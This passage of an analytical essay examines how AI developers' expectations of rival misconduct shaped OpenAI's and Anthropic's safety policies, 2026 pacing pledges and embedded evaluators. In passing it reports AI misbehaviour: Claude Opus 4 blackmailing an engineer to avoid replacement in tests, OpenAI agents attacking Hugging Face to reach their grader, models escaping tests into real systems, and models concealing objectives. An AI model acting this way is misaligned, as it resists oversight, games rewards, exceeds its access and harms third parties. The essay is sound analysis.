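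Garthoff's claim also concerns secret reports of what the other side was already doing. The United States couldn't openly rebut reports that its own agents had planted, and Soviet officials had no easy way to check them. A developer that reads a prediction of its own misconduct in the newspaper can at least reply and offer its rivals evidence that the prediction is wrong.

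## What AI developers' own documents show about expected misconduct by rivals

AI developers have left a more open record of their suspicions than the Soviet leadership did. A lawsuit exposed the emails of OpenAI's founders, and developers now publish safety policies in which they discuss their competitors. In four episodes between 2015 and 2026, a developer acted, or prepared to act, on what it expected of a rival. For each episode, this section examines what the developer expected and of whom, where the expectation came from, what the developer then did, and what else could explain those actions.

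### OpenAI's founders and the fear of Google

On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk about AI. He thought it was almost certainly impossible to stop people from developing it, and wrote that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". Google had bought DeepMind, a London AI company, the year before. Altman proposed a nonprofit that would support regulation and whose technology would belong to the world. Musk thought the idea was probably worth a conversation, and that December they and several co-founders announced OpenAI.

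Fear of DeepMind continued to influence decisions. In February 2016, during a discussion of salaries, Musk told the other founders to offer more, because otherwise DeepMind would beat them. He wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress", and that it would be very bad news if DeepMind won, given its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". In September 2017 the co-founder Ilya Sutskever told Musk that he also worried that Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, could create an "AGI dictatorship". He then objected that the company structure Musk wanted could make Musk a dictator.

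OpenAI's founders expected Google to gain too much power and didn't trust it with that power. They weren't predicting that it would skip a particular test or break a safety promise, so the case fits the definition of misconduct only loosely. They seem to have formed the expectation themselves, since Musk had invested in DeepMind and knew Hassabis. Musk and Altman had both publicly recommended Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), so an outside writer did influence their general worries about AI. But Bostrom was mainly warning about machines that people might fail to control.

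OpenAI's founders responded by adding a competitor. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, each firm puts a larger share of its resources into speed when it has more rivals, so the founders may have contributed to the kind of race they feared. Nobody knows how careful Google would have been without OpenAI, or whether someone else would have started a similar company. Grace objects to the premise, which Altman held, that AI was coming anyway, because it treats everyone else's plans as fixed.

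The emails became public through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which went to trial in 2026. Musk accused Altman and others of abandoning the nonprofit's purpose, so it helped him if the founders' fear of Google looked sincere and selfless. It helped OpenAI too, because the need to keep up with Google could explain why it later sought so much private investment. Neither side had much reason to dwell on the founders' other possible motives, such as ambition or scientific curiosity. Emails from before the quarrel are better evidence than testimony from a decade later, but in the first one Altman was making a pitch to a rich man who was already known to worry about AI.

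### OpenAI's rule for a careless rival

OpenAI's safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), includes a rule for what the company would do about a careless rival. The framework is OpenAI's published policy on which risks it tests for and what safeguards it will apply. It covers severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. A model has "High" capability if it significantly increases existing risks of such harm, for example by helping a novice create a known biological threat. It has "Critical" capability if it creates an unprecedented kind of threat. OpenAI promises adequate safeguards for High models before deployment and for Critical models during development.

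The framework contains a competitor clause, a passage that makes a developer's commitments depend on what rivals do. If another company develops or releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires for that type of capability. It must first rigorously confirm that the rival has done this. It must also judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's, with information to support that claim. OpenAI's announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), gives the same four conditions but mentions only a rival that "releases" a system, while the framework also covers a rival that has developed one without releasing it.

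OpenAI justifies the clause by arguing that its own safeguards can remove less risk when a rival's system has none. If anyone can get help with a cyberattack from another company's model, a refusal from OpenAI's model protects fewer people.

A forecast of misconduct cannot trigger the clause. Even if everyone at OpenAI thought a rival was 90% likely to release an unprotected model next month, OpenAI would have nothing to confirm until the rival acted. The clause works much like the retaliating policy in the repeated game, where a company stays careful until its rival cuts corners. A rival that reads the clause learns that if it rushes, OpenAI could speed up too and reduce its advantage, which may make rushing less attractive. Unlike the retaliator in that game, though, OpenAI promises to remain more careful than its rival.

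That promise gives less protection than it might seem to. Suppose safeguards could be scored from 0 to 10, with OpenAI at 8 and a careless rival at 3. OpenAI could lower its score to just above 3 and still be more protective than the rival. If the rival then dropped to 1, OpenAI could drop to just above 1. Only the condition about overall risk would prevent this, and OpenAI decides whether that condition is met.

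Rivals' conduct can also affect OpenAI's decisions less visibly. Before OpenAI deploys a model with High capability, its Safety Advisory Group, a committee of senior staff, judges whether the safeguards are sufficient. Among other things, the group considers the baseline risk from other companies' models that have already crossed the same threshold. As with the competitor clause, forecasts of what rivals will do don't count. OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major deployments, but it doesn't attach the clause's four conditions to this judgement. The group could therefore accept weaker safeguards because of what rivals have already deployed, without OpenAI announcing that it had used the clause.

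It is unclear whether OpenAI has ever used the clause. If it did and followed its own rules, it should have said so publicly, so this would be fairly easy to check. Finding out whether the baseline assessment had lowered its standards would be much harder. Fear of careless rivals is also not the only explanation for either provision, since any company would like some freedom to relax burdensome rules.

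### Anthropic's change of policy in February 2026

Anthropic went further than OpenAI by changing its commitments before any rival had done what it feared. Earlier versions of its safety framework committed it not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, whatever other developers did. Version 3.0, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect on 24 February and ended that unconditional commitment. Anthropic argues that total risk depends on every developer, and that if one company paused while others went ahead with weak protections, the least careful would set the pace and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. It writes that this situation "has not yet arisen" but "looks likely enough that we want to prepare for it".

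This is the clearest documentary evidence that expecting rivals to behave badly can change a developer's commitments. Anthropic gives no probability and names no rival. It also cites no outside forecast, so the expectation appears to be its own.

The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The two differ most for AI that could do the work of large, top research teams. For such AI, Anthropic recommends that every developer make a strong argument that even attackers backed by leading states could not use or steal a model to cause a catastrophe. Its own plans include ambitious security research, complete logs of its important development work, and systematic tests of its models' behaviour. Anthropic says it cannot guarantee by itself that AI this advanced will be safe. It also publishes a roadmap of safety goals,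 which it describes as public goals and not hard commitments.

An appendix lists three situations in which competitors' behaviour triggers a commitment by Anthropic. The first two concern "highly capable" models, which for now means models that could fit two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one year.

| Situation | What Anthropic must have evidence of | What it promises |
|---|---|---|
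| Anthropic is in the lead | No competitor will soon have a highly capable model | To make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and to delay if necessary for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
| Competitors have strong protections | Every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make a strong argument of that kind | To match or exceed their overall risk reduction, and to delay until it can |
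| A competitor has a better safeguard | The safeguard is a significant improvement that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily to delay |

In the appendix, Anthropic does not promise to delay if competitors are close behind and either one of them is careless or Anthropic can't tell how careful they are. Anthropic admits that it often won't know which situation applies and will have to use its judgement.

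Uncertainty about rivals therefore has opposite effects under the two companies' rules. OpenAI keeps its safeguards until it has confirmed that a rival is careless. Anthropic, unless it is in the lead, has a duty to delay only if it has strong evidence that its rivals are careful. A critic's prediction that a rival will cut corners can't justify OpenAI relaxing its safeguards, but it could give Anthropic a reason to doubt that the evidence of care is strong enough, even if the prediction is wrong or not very persuasive.

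The requirement that every relevant competitor be careful makes this more likely. Suppose Anthropic counted an 80% chance as strong evidence (the policy gives no number), and each competitor were independently 90% likely to have strong protections. With two competitors, the chance that both do is 81%, so the commitment applies. With three, it is 73%, so the commitment lapses even though Anthropic's opinion of each company is the same. With two competitors, a forecast that lowers the figure for one from 90% to 70% reduces the joint chance to 63%. Forecasts about the company with the worst reputation therefore affect the joint chance most.

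When Anthropic is in the lead, forecasts of rivals' speed matter more than forecasts of their conduct. The company promises to delay only while it believes its lead is significant, so news that a competitor is catching up could end the commitment even if that competitor behaves responsibly. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model of a race had a similar feature.

#### The dispute over the change

Part of Anthropic's argument is that keeping an unconditional promise to pause could make the world less safe if the pause merely gave less careful companies the lead. The conditional commitments might also do some good that the old promise could not, because in an assurance game, a company that can show it will be careful if others are gives them a reason to be careful too. Anthropic hopes that if other developers make visible efforts on safety, such commitments will help to avoid an "inadvertent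 'race to the bottom'".

Anthropic also accepted new obligations. It must publish a Risk Report every three to six months, and must acknowledge when a model poses significant risks in absolute terms, even if it adds little to the risk from other companies' models. If Anthropic justifies going ahead partly by citing that existing risk, it must explain how its models and safeguards compare with those of competitors, how this affected its decision, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If this argument plays a major role in a report, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must approve the report. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy can give final approval to other reports. These rules make it harder for Anthropic to blame its rivals without evidence, but they don't forbid it from going ahead.

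Critics think Anthropic gave up too much in its new policy. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) relays complaints by Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode. One is that the policy abandons unilateral commitments to slow or stop when Anthropic can't give enough assurance about risk. Another concerns a comment, attributed to Anthropic, that "you can't do safety from second place". The comment is close to Altman's reasoning in 2015, with Anthropic now among the companies that must not lose.

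Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered Calvin with examples of costly choices, including supporting a California AI safety law, strictly filtering biological information and delaying the release of a powerful model called Mythos. thezvi accepts that these choices were costly, but suspects that in several cases other considerations compelled Anthropic to make them. Such choices are evidence of Anthropic's priorities, but they don't replace a promise that outsiders could have held it to.

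The policy may also make the situation it prepares for more likely. A rival that reads it now has less reason to expect Anthropic to pause, and may lower its own standards if it would be careful only when others are. This effect would be small if rivals never believed that Anthropic would keep its old promise. Neither the policy nor the dispute over it provides evidence of what they believed.

Anthropic also had reasons other than expected misconduct to rewrite the policy when it did. On 10 February, two weeks before the change, it published an assessment of its model Claude Opus 4.6. It judged that the model had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research that would have triggered further obligations under the old policy. But on the web page where it records changes to the policy, Anthropic (2026) admitted that it was becoming hard to rule out with confidence that the model had crossed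 the threshold. The old rules were about to become more demanding, whatever rivals did. Anthropic had also concluded that fixed lists of required safeguards were too rigid. Biggs's suspicion that some beliefs merely justify what people already want to do applies here, although we can't tell from the published record how much each reason counted.

Later versions kept the basic bargain. Version 3.1, in April, stated explicitly that Anthropic can pause whenever it thinks this appropriate, which it said had always been true. Later that month, version 3.2 let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers. Version 3.3, in May, revised the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic mentions no change to the three competitor situations in its notes on these versions. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has headings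 for changes to thresholds, coverage dates, redactions and governance, but none for competitors.

In November the Swedish technology site Techkoll relayed a *Financial Times* report that Anthropic had activated part of the policy (*Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen*, 2026). As an AI-written summary, it is weak evidence, and it doesn't establish that the competitor commitments were involved.

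Anthropic didn't obviously start to rush in the months after the change. Amodei wrote in October that the company had held Mythos back from February to June, and that this had probably used up much of its lead of several months. If he is right, Anthropic delayed a powerful model in the same period that it dropped its unconditional promise to do so. A company can weaken its commitments because it expects rivals to behave badly and still act carefully itself, at least for a while. But this account comes from Anthropic's own chief executive, and a company that is several months ahead has less reason to hurry.

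### The pledges of September 2026

The fourth episode began on 12 September 2026, when Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called on developers to improve their models more slowly. He proposed that they first give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to that of employees, so that the evaluators could report incidents and check whether companies followed their safety practices. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and limits on the pace of development, with help from governments where competition law was an obstacle. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step unilaterally, and Altman pledged the same day that OpenAI would match this commitment.

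Amodei warned of a race to the bottom among AI companies, driven by commercial incentives, but also hoped for a "race to the top", in which one company's good practices put pressure on others to adopt them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that when job candidates choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Almost without fail, he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice after a few candidates have done so. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi worries that candidates may name whichever practice they think Anthropic wants to hear about, which would mislead the other companies about what matters to recruits.

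Besides setting an example, embedded evaluators could provide better evidence that a rival is being careful than the rival's own word. Amodei calls them the key to verifying any promise to slow down, and compares them to supervisors who work inside banks. They could also provide the strong evidence about competitors that Anthropic's policy requires before its second commitment applies. The value of the September pledges therefore depends on what the evaluators can see and publish.

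By December, both companies had let evaluators in, on different terms.

| Company | Evaluator | Work |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | METR | Six staff with broad internal access assess risks, incidents and safety practices |
| OpenAI | Apollo Research | Six staff spend four months studying whether models try to subvert human control, and whether anyone would notice |
| OpenAI | METR | An assessment of misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards |
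| OpenAI | Transluce | A six-week review of OpenAI's tests of how well its models' behaviour matches what people intend |
| OpenAI | Goodfire | Analysis of what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Anthropic came closer to keeping its promise. On 15 October, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had begun to receive employee-like access. The team has company hardware, office space and internal tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Anthropic said METR could publish its findings without prior approval, with limited redactions of information such as customer data and details of how the models are built.

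METR had already begun another assessment inside Anthropic a month before Amodei's essay. It ran from 12 August to 29 October and examined how far AI was speeding up AI research. A German repost of the results, uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, includes METR's account of the conditions. METR could freely publish its overall conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers. METR warned that the public would have to rely on its judgement far more than was ideal. Competition therefore limited information that might have reassured Anthropic's rivals. The terms may have been different for the team announced in October, but this assessment shows that a company can withhold much of the evidence even from a report by evaluators it has welcomed.

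OpenAI's version fell further short. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, describes the work as a pilot. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) mentions "scoped rules of access", and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes an engagement of only six weeks. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (writing as thezvi) praises the choice of assessors but argues that none of the projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, a central purpose of the pledge. The assessors cannot see OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and OpenAI restricts whom they can talk to. METR had proposed a broader survey than OpenAI agreed to.

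The rules bar Apollo from publishing what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. But Apollo can say when OpenAI has refused to confirm something, and OpenAI can't demand a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. Mikita Balesni, one of three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed, said he had watched outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access and asked colleagues why such talks were necessary after Altman's promise. All three researchers regarded the pilot as a retreat from that promise. They are in dispute with the company, but they also knew its safety work from inside. thezvi adds that Anthropic hasn't fully delivered on the promise of employee-like access either.

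#### What else could explain the pledges

Altman's same-day reply suggests that Anthropic's pledge at least affected when OpenAI made its own and what it promised, but OpenAI might have acted anyway. In July a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to break into the system that graded their performance. Amodei's two stated reasons for slowing down were this attack and the fact that AI had begun to speed up its own development. He said less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. Both companies therefore had reasons to promise more oversight that didn't depend on what they expected of each other.

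Other pressures came after the pledge, so they can explain only how OpenAI carried it out. Later in September, both companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which includes a voluntary commitment to independent outside assessment. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI linked the November agreements to this accord, and that California sued OpenAI the same week, citing the Hugging Face attack and 79 other incidents. OpenAI had probably been negotiating with the four organisations for longer than that, so the lawsuit is unlikely to have prompted the negotiations. The accord is a more likely cause. thezvi notes that OpenAI didn't mention Altman's stronger pledge when it announced the pilot, and finds it plausible that the pilot satisfies the accord. If so, Anthropic's example may have led OpenAI to make the pledge without determining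 how OpenAI carried it out.

Anthropic then went beyond its first step. In the second essay, on 30 November, Amodei announced that it had delayed the start of training for its next major model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (Mathur) reports that the company was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects, and that Amodei said no safety or security incident had prompted the delay. Amodei called six weeks substantial in an industry where leading American companies are often only a few months apart. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models.

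These steps are some evidence against the idea that a developer will hurry whenever it expects its rivals to. Anthropic had written in February that pausing alone might make the world less safe, yet in the autumn it slowed down without any assurance that others would follow. It may have thought its lead was large enough, or that a short delay would do it little harm. Anthropic's payoff from being careful alone may also be much higher than the 0 assumed in the assurance game.

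Tech Trenches' blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* offers a less flattering explanation for Anthropic's training delay. Anthropic's shares had begun trading on 19 November, and a reputation for safety may help to sell them. Nobody outside the company saw the original training date or can check when training starts, and Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is good enough. It had also kept selling new products, releasing one model ten days after the first essay and two more ten days before the listing. However, the post doesn't treat the delay as pure invention. Anthropic had already disclosed it in the prospectus it filed on 26 October, where a false statement could have had legal consequences. It listed the delay there as a risk to investors and warned that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors.

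### Do any of the documents credit an outside prediction?

These documents contain no statement that an outside critic's prediction of misconduct changed what a developer did. OpenAI's founders relied on their own opinion of Google. OpenAI's competitor clause depends on confirmed conduct, and Anthropic presented its expectations in February 2026 as its own judgement. In September Amodei cited the pace of progress and the Hugging Face attack, and linked to METR's investigation of the attack, which was a report of past conduct rather than a prediction.

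In 2023 an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from technology, called for a pause on giant AI experiments. Amodei wrote in 2026 that a pause had made little sense at the time because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He attributed his later support for a slowdown to changes in AI rather than to persuasion by critics.

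In its policy's change notes, Anthropic acknowledges only one outside influence, feedback from readers that some wording in version 3.0 was unclear. In response, the company defined one of its thresholds more precisely and stated more clearly that it is free to pause. Anthropic says neither edit significantly changed the policy, and it doesn't say that the readers predicted the company would behave badly.

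Anthropic disclosed the delay to investors in October. On 19 November, Techkoll reported that the Future of Life Institute and its chair, Max Tegmark, had criticised Anthropic for racing towards AI that can build itself. Amodei announced the delay eleven days later and called for limits on that kind of AI. The timing of the announcement alone could make the critics look more influential than they were.

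The fact that developers' documents don't credit critics is only weak evidence that critics had no influence. A chief executive has little reason to admit that a hostile forecast changed his plans, and a company's judgement of its rivals draws on newspapers, analysts and conversations with people who read them. Anthropic's belief in February that careless rivals were likely may have come partly from such sources. Internal drafts and messages from before and after a prominent prediction would be better evidence than any published policy. Outsiders can read OpenAI's early emails only because its founders ended up in court, and California's lawsuit may make later ones public.

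## How public distrust changes a developer's incentives, disclosures and staff

A critic can affect a developer by persuading its customers, investors and employees, even without changing the mind of a rival or a chief executive. These groups' opinion of the company influences how much it gains from being careful, how much bad news it can publish without serious harm to its business, and who is willing to work there.

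### What care earns

Suppose auditors test a developer's safety work. A careful developer gets a clean audit 90% of the time, and a careless one 50% of the time because auditors miss things. Observers (customers, investors and regulators) see the result and revise their estimate of the probability that the developer is careful. The developer's reward is 100 times that probability, so it gets 73 units if observers think it is 73% likely to be careful. Being careful subtracts 10 units from this reward.

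Suppose observers initially think there is a 60% chance that the developer is careful. Out of 100 developers like this one, they would expect 54 of the 60 careful ones and 20 of the 40 careless ones to pass the audit. A pass therefore raises their belief that the developer is careful to 54/74, or 73%, and a fail lowers it to 6/26, or 23%. The expected reward is 68 for a careful developer and 48 for a careless one, so care adds 20, which is twice its cost.

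| Belief before the audit | After a clean audit | After a failed audit | What care adds to the expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 17% | 2% | 5.8 |
| 60% | 73% | 23% | 20 |
| 95% | 97% | 79% | 7.2 |

Observers who start out 10% confident in the developer attribute a clean audit to luck, and those who start out 95% confident excuse a failed one. In both cases, the audit changes their minds too little to make care worth 10 units. With these numbers, care is worthwhile for the developer only if observers' initial confidence is between about 19% and 92%.

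A prediction of misconduct can therefore help or harm, depending on how much observers trusted the developer beforehand. If it lowers their belief that the developer is careful from 95% to 60%, it gives a complacent developer a reason to take care. A fall from 60% to 10% removes that reason, while a fall from 60% to 30% leaves the incentive unchanged, because care still adds 14 units. The differences are larger if customers buy only from developers they think are more likely careful than not. Care then adds 40 units at a starting belief of 60% but nothing at 10% or 95%, because neither audit result would change a customer's decision at those levels.

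Better audits would fix the problem even if no one became more trusting. If careless developers passed only 10% of audits instead of 50%, care would add 39 units at a starting belief of 10% and 25 at 95%. The evaluators whom Anthropic and OpenAI let in during autumn 2026 could have this effect if they detect carelessness that earlier audits missed. But if critics convinced observers that all audits were worthless, care would add nothing at any starting belief.

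The example also assumes that observers reward care, and some do. Thompson (2026) writes in *AI Safety Is Having a Moment* that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who trained new models, left OpenAI for Anthropic because of Anthropic's reputation for safety. The State of AI, a little-known website, argues that Anthropic's willingness to name AI's dangers has also helped it stand out commercially.

Other observers punish a developer for restraint. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) describes Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, which began when the company refused to let the government use its models for every lawful purpose, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump said he had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. A district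 court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but an appeals panel upheld the designation in September. Anthropic told investors that the dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ended, and that customers might delay or cancel purchases. Customers who fear displeasing the government have more reason to buy less from Anthropic if they are more confident in its restraint.

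### How distrust can last

So far the starting belief has been left unexplained. Stephen Coate and Glenn Loury (1993), in *Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?*, explain how a pessimistic belief could arise and keep proving correct. In their model, employers can't see directly whether a worker has the skills for a demanding job. Workers decide beforehand whether to acquire those skills, which is harder for some than for others. Employers see a noisy test result and the worker's group, and set a pass mark for each group. If they believe that few members of a group have the skills, they demand such a high score that training is seldom worthwhile. Few members then train, so the employers are right. Another group that is equally able and finds training no harder can have many skilled members because employers expect it to.

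The audit example can produce the same pattern. Suppose 10% of developers are always careful, 30% never are, and the other 60% are careful only if care adds more than its usual cost of 10 units. If observers think 10% of developers are careful, care adds only 5.8 units, so the middle group isn't careful and the observers are right. If observers think 70% are careful, care adds 19.6 units, so the middle group is careful and the observers are right again. A forecaster could therefore have an excellent record in either industry. Predictions would have to lower observers' estimate from 70% to below 19% to move the trusting industry into the distrustful state, but would only have to raise it from 10% to just above 19% to do the reverse.

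Coate and Loury also found that forcing employers to treat the groups equally may not help, because employers might lower the pass mark for the distrusted group so far that its members could get the job without training. Asking observers to give developers the benefit of the doubt has a similar weakness, because a developer that is trusted without evidence is in a situation close to the one in the bottom row of the table.

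Their model assumes a large number of anonymous workers, none of whom can change what employers think of the group. Leading AI developers are few and well known, and anyone can look up their records. A careful developer can therefore build a good reputation even if the industry's doesn't improve, unless observers have trouble telling the companies apart.

In *A Theory of Collective Reputations*, Jean Tirole (1996) gives history a larger role. Some people in his model are always honest, some are always dishonest, and the rest behave well only if it pays. They deal with a series of partners, who have imperfect information about anyone's past and can't tell newcomers from old hands. After a period of widespread cheating, partners suspect even people with clean records, who may have cheated without getting caught. If partners then offer them only work that requires little trust, a clean record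 earns them little, and they may as well cheat. Newcomers can suffer for the misconduct of people who left long ago. A short spell of good behaviour may not restore trust, but a long enough one can. Because the decline starts with real misconduct, the model fits reports of past conduct better than predictions.

Anthropic seems to think that AI developers share a reputation. According to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, it told investors that a serious safety incident at any frontier developer could damage the whole industry and hurt its own business, even if Anthropic's models weren't at fault. This is weak evidence that customers blame one developer for another's conduct, because a company going public has legal reasons to list whatever might go wrong. Such companies commonly disclose a wide range of risks, according to Jay Ritter,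 an expert on share offerings cited in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

Developers can also damage each other's reputations. In the trial over Musk's lawsuit, his lawyers attacked Altman's credibility with testimony from former OpenAI figures, including Sutskever and the former board member Helen Toner. Altman testified that Musk had wanted to control OpenAI and profit from it. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* concludes from the testimony that no head of an AI company can easily present himself as more ethical than his rivals. If readers drew the same conclusion, each man's attack may have lowered trust in his own company too. But these were accusations and reports of past conduct, and there is no sign that anyone measured their effect on customers' trust or either company's safety work.

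### Do developers pay for candour?

A developer that worries about its reputation may decide to hide bad news. Suppose tests show that a model sometimes deceives its users. Publishing the result would do the developer 20 units of harm through lost sales and hostile headlines. Hiding it would do the developer no harm unless the truth came out, in which case the harm would be 60 units. Publishing is the better choice for the developer if the chance of discovery is above one-third.

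Now suppose critics have predicted misconduct and treat any bad finding as proof that they were right, so that publishing one does the developer 40 units of harm. The chance of discovery above which publishing is the better choice rises to two-thirds. A developer that puts that chance at 50% would have published before but now keeps quiet. If developers learn from each other to keep quiet, the public finds out less about all of them.

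Some critics reply that leniency rewards selective reporting. A developer that expects thanks for every disclosure can publish small faults, leave out large ones, and restrict what outside evaluators examine. In the example, if critics also double the penalty for exposed concealment, from 60 to 120, the threshold falls back to one-third. Critics can therefore be severe towards candid developers without discouraging candour, provided they are proportionally more severe towards those that hide things. This is difficult in practice because critics have nothing to quote when a developer never wrote a report.

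Distrust can force disclosure. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed in separate papers in 1981 that if everyone knows a seller has information and can prove what it knows, buyers interpret silence as bad news. The sellers with the best results publish them. Buyers then think worse of those who stay silent, so the sellers with the next-best results publish too, and so on until only those with the worst results have nothing to gain by publishing. But this only works if buyers know what information exists, and outsiders often don't know which tests a developer has run. A developer that expects to have to publish its findings may also prefer not to run a test.

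Anthropic's blackmail tests of 2025 are a well-documented case of a developer's candour attracting bad publicity. In May that year, the company published the results of safety tests on Claude Opus 4. In one fictional scenario, the model read emails revealing that it was about to be replaced and that the engineer responsible for replacing it was having an affair. Even when the emails indicated that the replacement shared its values, the model tried to blackmail the engineer in 84% of runs. The result made headlines, many of which gave little indication of how artificial the scenario was. Yet a month later Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), which reported tests of 16 models from several developers and found that rivals' models also resorted to blackmail. In October 2026 the company was still warning, in a document for investors, that models might resist shutdown or engage in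 blackmail, CBS News reports.

Anthropic kept publishing despite the publicity in this case, although the second study also helped it commercially by making blackmail look like a problem with AI in general rather than with Claude. Developers can also be criticized for not publishing. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without the usual report on its safety tests, was criticized for the omission, and published a short report about three weeks later.

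The incidents of summer 2026 also give no evidence that developers stopped disclosing problems. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Researcher Resigns With Warning About Dangers of AI Development* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic announced, about a week apart, that their models had broken out of tests and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The second announcement came after the first had already caused a stir. But the models had entered other people's systems, so neither company could have counted on secrecy. California later cited OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face in its lawsuit, and it is too early to tell whether the suit will make OpenAI or its rivals less forthcoming.

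There is better evidence that people at AI companies adjust what they say to suit their audience. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race* quotes Coxon as writing that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" but express fear in private. If he is right, they may worry more about seeming hysterical than about being accused of misconduct.

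Readers disagree about how candid Anthropic's prospectus is. Nolan calls its risk disclosures perhaps the wildest ever from a company trying to go public. In it, Anthropic warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and admitted that its models had become better at concealing their objectives, which might make it harder for the company to measure whether they behave as intended. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, complains that the company mentioned existential risk only briefly and wanted to sound as much like a normal company as possible. He thinks it played down both the danger and its own willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

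Both readings can be right, because the prospectus is alarming compared with other companies' prospectuses but mild compared with what Anthropic's own researchers say. The State of AI points out that Anthropic had discussed existential risk for years with little at stake, whereas the warnings in a prospectus carry legal liability. Liability gives a company a reason to name dangers, but the wish for a high share price gives it a reason to describe them calmly. If Mowshowitz is right, that wish also discouraged Anthropic from being candid about how much profit it would give up for safety, since investors may not want to hear it.

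None of these cases shows a developer publishing less because critics had punished it for an earlier disclosure. But the sample is biased because it excludes findings that developers decided to hide.

### Who leaves and who stays

Predictions of misconduct may also change who works at a developer. The economist Albert Hirschman wrote in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that people can respond to an organisation's decline by leaving or by complaining from within. He worried that those who care most about quality would leave first, depriving the organisation of its most effective complainers.

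Suppose a developer has 100 researchers, 30 of whom would refuse to help release an untested model. The company can't release it if 25 or more refuse. Someone publishes a prediction that the company will release untested models. Eight of the 30 leave in disgust, and only two of their eight replacements are as cautious. Now 24 would refuse, so the company can release the model. The prediction would have had the opposite effect if the eight had stayed and won over some colleagues, or if managers had dropped the plan for fear of losing more staff.

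#### The OpenAI departures of 2024

In May 2024 Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike left OpenAI, where they had led a team working on how to control AI systems smarter than people. OpenAI had promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by 2023, but dissolved the team after they left. Leike wrote publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had resigned the month before, said he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly as it approached AGI. That August he told *Fortune* that only about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had worked on AGI safety remained.

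Leike objected to conduct he had already seen, whereas Kokotajlo predicted future conduct. Both had formed their opinions inside the company. If OpenAI's safety work got worse afterwards, the departures may have contributed, but so may whatever made people leave.

Leike joined Anthropic soon after leaving OpenAI, which suggests that distrust of one developer can move cautious people to another without removing them from the industry. His move left OpenAI with less internal resistance and Anthropic with more. But a cautious researcher who distrusts every developer, and acts on that distrust, has no leading AI company left to join.

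#### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Coxon has shown both kinds of distrust. He joined OpenAI in 2023 and moved to Anthropic in May 2026 because he thought it was more transparent about safety, according to Mint's *Who is Jacob Coxon?*. On 8 September he resigned and said he was leaving the industry. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" in a post that more than 100 million people saw within about a day.

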